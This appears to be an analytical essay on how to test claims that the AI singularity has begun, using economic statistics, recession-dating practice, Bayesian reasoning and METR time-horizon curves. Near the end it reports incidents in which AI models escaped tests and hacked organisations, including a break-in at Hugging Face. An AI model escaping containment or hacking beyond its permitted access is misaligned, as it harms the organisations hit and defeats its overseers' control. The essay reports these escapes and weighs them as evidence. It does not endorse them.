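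People who think the singularity has begun can reply that it would show up in economic statistics last. AI could already be better than the best researchers while most companies were still rewriting their software contracts. The Stanford lab knew this when it chose its indicators, but it wanted direct measures of economic impact and left out more speculative early signs.

The reply holds for the other meanings of "singularity", because machines could become superhuman or begin to improve themselves well before economic growth sped up. But someone who claims that an economic singularity has begun can't use it, because they are claiming that growth has already sped up.

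The delay in the statistics themselves is fairly short, and any long delay would come from slow adoption. The government publishes its third estimate of a quarter's growth almost three months after the quarter ends, and ordinary growth can go from 2.2% to 4.3% in between without meaning much. If annual growth doubled from 3% to 6%, then 12%, then 24%, the 6% year might pass for a boom, but hardly anyone would doubt by the 12% year that growth had broken from its past.

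Statistics can also miss gains entirely. If a free chatbot replaces a lawyer's letter that used to cost $300, the person is better off, but measured output may fall. In 2015, Nordhaus addressed the same complaint about the free internet. He valued Americans' personal time online at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of output. His assumptions actually multiply out to about $400 billion, but even that would have added only a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth since 1995. Free AI may be worth more than that, but it would have to be worth vastly more to hide growth of 20% a year.

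How early economists could detect a break in growth depends on the kind of break. Nordhaus thought the signs would be clear long before workers became unnecessary, leaving people time to decide what sort of society they wanted. In Hanson's example, a new era first affects growth in 2041, when it raises the yearly rate from 3% to about 3.2%. Economists could not distinguish that increase from ordinary fluctuations, yet by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

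## How to test a claim that the singularity has begun

To tell a correct claim that a new era has begun from a mistaken one, people have to agree on a test before they look at the evidence. Someone who announced a new era in the first year of Hanson's example would be right, but couldn't have known it from the growth figures. Someone else could announce one during an ordinary boom and feel just as sure.

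### What to settle in advance

- The meaning. Which of the five criteria is the claim about?
- The quantity. What will people measure, count or rank?
- The threshold. What result would count, and how long would it have to last?
- The date. By when would the result show, if the claim were true?

A test of the claim that AI has begun to improve itself faster and faster could measure the time a company needs to achieve a fixed gain on an unchanged set of tasks. The threshold could be that this time gets shorter for three generations of models in a row by the end of 2027, while spending on chips grows no faster than before. If the times haven't shortened by then, the claim has failed.

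People can make almost any result support their side once they have seen it. When a new Claude model took the lead on the ARC-AGI puzzles in July 2026, *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026), from the enthusiastic newsletter The Innermost Loop, reported that the model's score was four times the previous best, while Live Science compared the same score with people's, which are far higher. Both comparisons are accurate, but the score can't settle whether the singularity has begun unless somebody has said beforehand what score would.

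People can agree on what the singularity means and still disagree about whether it has begun. Van Rooyen put the question to Sidley and to Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, and both took self-improvement as the test. Sidley said the singularity had started, and Rosman said it hadn't. Sidley based his claim about the present mainly on a prediction that Claude will design and write the next version of Claude, with people overseeing only "at the edges". If the two had also agreed on how much human work would count as more than the edges, they could have waited for the next Claude to see who was right.

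### Why a beginning needs hindsight

A burst of AI progress is the start of an intelligence explosion only if progress keeps accelerating, just as a few wet days are the start of the rainy season only if the rain continues. Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

Economists face a similar problem in dating recessions. In the United States, a committee of the private National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when they begin and end. The committee looks for a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It names a turning point only when it has enough data to avoid major revisions later, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*.

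The NBER committee that dates US recessions takes months to announce that one has begun or ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the delay for every turning point since 1980. The shortest was four months, for the collapse at the start of the pandemic, and the longest was 21 months, for the recovery that began in 1991. On average, the committee took about seven months to announce a downturn and fifteen to announce a recovery. It has never changed a date it announced.

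The US recession that followed the peak of December 2007 was not formally declared until 1 December 2008. Someone could have correctly announced it in January 2008 without being able to prove it, and someone else could still have mistakenly denied it that summer. The Federal Reserve didn't wait for proof and started cutting interest rates in September 2007. Governments could likewise prepare for runaway AI before anyone can show that it has begun.

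The committee's three tests (depth, spread and duration) also work fairly well for the singularity. The committee lets an extreme result on one test make up for a weaker result on another, so it counted the 2020 recession even though it lasted only two months. If progress doubled in speed at only one AI company, the speedup would be weak on spread and would need to be very large or last a long time to make up for that.

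Unlike a recession, an intelligence explosion has to last to count as one. If a speed-up in AI research faded after a year, it would not have been an intelligence explosion. But if the economy recovers right after the committee announces a recession, the committee calls the recovery a new expansion and leaves the recession in the record.

The committee also has no fixed rule for weighing its evidence. The popular rule of thumb, two quarters of falling output, would have missed the 2001 recession. The committee can rely on judgment because it has many past recessions to compare and its members have little to gain from either answer. But nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and many of the people who announce one own shares in AI companies. A fixed rule is therefore safer for judging whether the singularity has begun, even if it occasionally gives the wrong answer.

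### Comparing with the best rival explanation

While people wait for the date they have set, they can still weigh the evidence that comes in. A piece of evidence supports a claim only if it was likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if the best rival explanation is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the support:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its chance if the rival is true).

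Take the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test of the claim that runaway self-improvement has begun. The rival claim is that it hasn't, and that AI excels where a computer can check the answers. To use made-up numbers, suppose that in the summer of 2026 someone gave the first claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a proof that year had a 60% chance if that claim was true and a 40% chance if the rival was. The proof then multiplies the odds by 1.5 (60/40), which raises the first claim's probability from 20% to 27%.

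The table shows what happens with a weaker rival.

| Rival explanation | Chance of a proof if the rival is true | Odds multiply by | Claim rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI excels where answers can be checked | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| AI has hardly improved since 2024 | 1% | 60 | 94% |

I suspect many people who found the proof conclusive were comparing it with something like the second row. But hardly anyone who follows AI believes it has stood still since 2024, so ruling out that explanation shows very little.

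Once AI has proved one famous conjecture, both explanations predict that it will prove others, so each new proof multiplies the odds by something close to 1. Ten proofs therefore multiply the odds by much less than 58, which is roughly what multiplying by 1.5 ten times would give.

Better evidence would be something the rival doesn't predict, such as new models arriving sooner and sooner without any more people or chips. If that had a 50% chance under the claim and 5% under the rival, seeing it would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 71%. Not seeing it would lower the probability to about 12%.

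People will disagree about the numbers, but they will find out whether they disagree about how likely the claim was to begin with or about what it predicts.

### Testing the shape of the curve

For claims about growth curves, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a statistical test. Suppose ability, I, grows according to

dI/dt = a × I^p.

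Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(dI/dt) = log a + p × log I.

When the logarithm of growth per month is plotted against the logarithm of the level, the slope is p. This is Roodman's equation with p in place of 1 + B, so a slope of 1 means exponential growth and a slope above 1 means faster-than-exponential growth. Jafari and colleagues would estimate the slope over a moving window and accept that it is above 1 only if the difference is larger than the margin of error. They also require that limits on electricity, memory and data transfer aren't already holding growth back.

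METR's time horizons are a simple example. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon was about one hour and had been doubling every seven months. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months.

1. Growth per month is the level times 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), divided by the doubling time. That gives 0.10 hours a month at the start and 5.2 at the end.
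2. Growth per month therefore rose 52.5-fold, while the level rose 27-fold.
3. So p = log 52.5 / log 27, or about 1.2.

If p stayed at 1.2, the horizon would become infinite in about 26 months, early in 2029. That date is unreliable because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the calculation doesn't test whether a line is the right shape. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* acknowledges the same problem with one of its measures, for which it fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to two data points.

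The starting doubling time of seven months is also doubtful. It was an average since 2019, and METR already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. If horizons were doubling every four months by March 2025, p would be only 1.03, and the projected horizon wouldn't become infinite until about 2040. Seven months does seem too long, because with that starting pace and p at 1.2, the horizon would have taken about 24 months to grow from one hour to 27, and it took 20.

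Jafari and colleagues give a formula for how many measurements the test requires. Suppose the measurements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 27 hours, and each estimate of growth is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Distinguishing a slope of 1.2 from a slope of 1 would then take about 43 independent measurements, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

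The test also requires a fixed set of tasks, but METR used newer and harder ones for the latest figure, so part of the change in p could come from the new tasks.

The most serious problem is the choice of scale. Moving the scale's zero changes p, although the paper claims that p stays the same however the scores are rescaled. Suppose horizons had grown exponentially from 1 hour to 27, so that p was exactly 1. If one hour is added to every level, they run from 2 to 28. Monthly growth still rises 27-fold, but the level rises only 14-fold, so p comes out at 1.25. That is higher than the 1.2 in the example, and the increase comes entirely from moving the zero. Ability scores are open to this problem because nobody knows where the zero of ability is, whereas hours have a natural zero.

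Even a reliable p above 1 wouldn't show that AI was improving itself, because companies could produce the same curve by increasing their spending faster and faster.

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be achieved. They listed nine abilities it would need, such as learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They gave each a starting probability of 50%, reasoning that no law of nature or logic rules it out. Then they used Bayes' rule to raise these probabilities based on seven milestones, including Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts. The average came to 83%, which they took as the probability of achieving AGI.

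The number isn't tied to a date or to the speed of progress, so it would have been the same if the seven milestones had taken two years or a hundred. Failures don't affect it either, since an ability without any milestones stays at 50%. If a general intelligence needs all nine abilities, averaging the nine final figures is a mistake. Multiplying them, which assumes the abilities are independent, gives about 14%.

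### Moved thresholds

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, describes this as the same prediction with a later date. But Musk had said in July that we were already in the singularity, so by "singularity" he can't have meant superhuman ability at everything digital. In November, twelve weeks after the August prediction, he announced superintelligence because of the Riemann proof, so his threshold had dropped from everything digital to one spectacular result.

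Sceptics can raise a threshold, or choose one that nothing could ever reach. Crowcroft told Live Science that AI improvements that come mainly from AI are "slowly arriving", but he still sees this as only tools making tools. He could say the same if AI designed its successor without any help.

The cure for both is to write the threshold down early, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks.

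### What speakers stand to gain

When Altman made his announcement, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. Investors will presumably pay more for a company they believe is at the centre of the singularity. Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the AI industry, and he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars.

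People with these incentives may still be right, but the incentives affect how much weight their word deserves. The same rule applies, which is to ask how likely the person would be to say this if it weren't true. Altman said nearly the same thing in June 2025, when AI could do far less, so his saying it again in July 2026 is weak evidence. But he also sees unreleased models, which is a reason to give his word more weight than that of an outside commentator with the same incentives.

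A company can have reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. The Innermost Loop reports that in the same week as Altman's announcement, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 below its own danger threshold for automated research. An AI company usually wants its model to look powerful, which makes the rating more believable. But Anthropic also had a reason to rate the model low, since crossing the threshold would have brought unwelcome attention.

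### Vivid incidents

Musk's July announcement was a reply to a list posted online, which is reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a Chinese financial news report. The list has five items from April to July: a large number of software flaws found by Anthropic's AI, three results on old mathematical problems, and the break-in at Hugging Face. All five come from mathematics and hacking, where results can be checked, so they fit the rival explanation just as well. The list also leaves out failures. Showing a trend would require the number of attempts, or a count over several years of how many problems on a ranked list had been solved.

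Bauschard (2026) suggests in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that the beginning of the singularity might look like six days in November. His examples include the Riemann proof, two companies' rival proofs of another conjecture, the theory of quantum gravity and Alexandr Wang's essay on superintelligence. He also mentions a historian who used GPT-6.2 Astra to name, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808.

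The sketchbook is the most interesting item, because no computer can check the answer. The others overlap more than they seem to. Wang wrote his essay because of the Riemann proof, so counting both counts the proof twice. The rival proofs appeared five hours apart, which probably reflects competition between the companies more than the speed of progress. Six days is also far too short to show acceleration.

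The break-in at Hugging Face is the most vivid incident. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test. Crowcroft blames incompetence, and says that he and his colleagues built a system with double firewalls that lets Britain's health service work safely on confidential data. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also escaped from a test and hacked several organisations. Careless testing at both companies would explain the two escapes about as well as runaway self-improvement would, although the second escape makes it harder to call the first a fluke.

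### Altman's statement and Marcus's denial

The table applies the four questions to Altman's announcement of July 2026 and to Marcus's reply.

| | Altman: "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Marcus: "we just are not actually there yet" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Not given | Several, above all Good's ultraintelligent machine |
| Quantity | None | How many of ten tasks AI can do |
| Threshold | None | AI does them as well as the best people |
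| Date | None | End of 2027 for the bet; superintelligence "most likely not this decade" |

Reporters had to interpret Altman's remark for themselves, and they did so differently. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Mint described the singularity as the stage when AI overtakes human intelligence. Khaleej Times wrote that Altman expects a gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding, and warned readers not to take the remark as confirmation of AGI.

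The fairest reading of his claim is probably that it refers to self-improvement, since that is what his 2025 essay discussed. By the test suggested above, the time needed for a fixed gain should then get shorter for three model generations in a row by the end of 2027. The evidence so far is not encouraging. By OpenAI's own measure, its models have improved only slightly faster over the past year than before, and its researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas. But five months is a short time, and an early explosion would look much like ordinary progress. His claim is unproven and, by this test, will remain so for at least another year.

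If he meant only that a gradual change is under way, it is hard to see why he also said, "This is the moment," because a gradual change has no single moment.

Marcus does much better on the four questions. He tests several meanings, and for the most important one he uses tasks he chose long before he knew the results. Even after the autumn's results in mathematics, AI is well short of completing all ten tasks, so he is right that machines don't yet surpass the best people at everything.

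His point about companies rehiring staff is weaker. They might well rehire even if self-improvement had begun inside the AI labs, because most companies would still be using last year's models and working out what they are good for.

Marcus also goes further than his evidence when he writes that we aren't there "no matter how you slice it". He tests for Good's ultraintelligent machine but not for the start of self-improvement, which could begin while AI is still worse than people at screenplays and legal briefs. If progress keeps speeding up through 2027, historians may date the singularity's start to before his post, even though he was right about the ten tasks.
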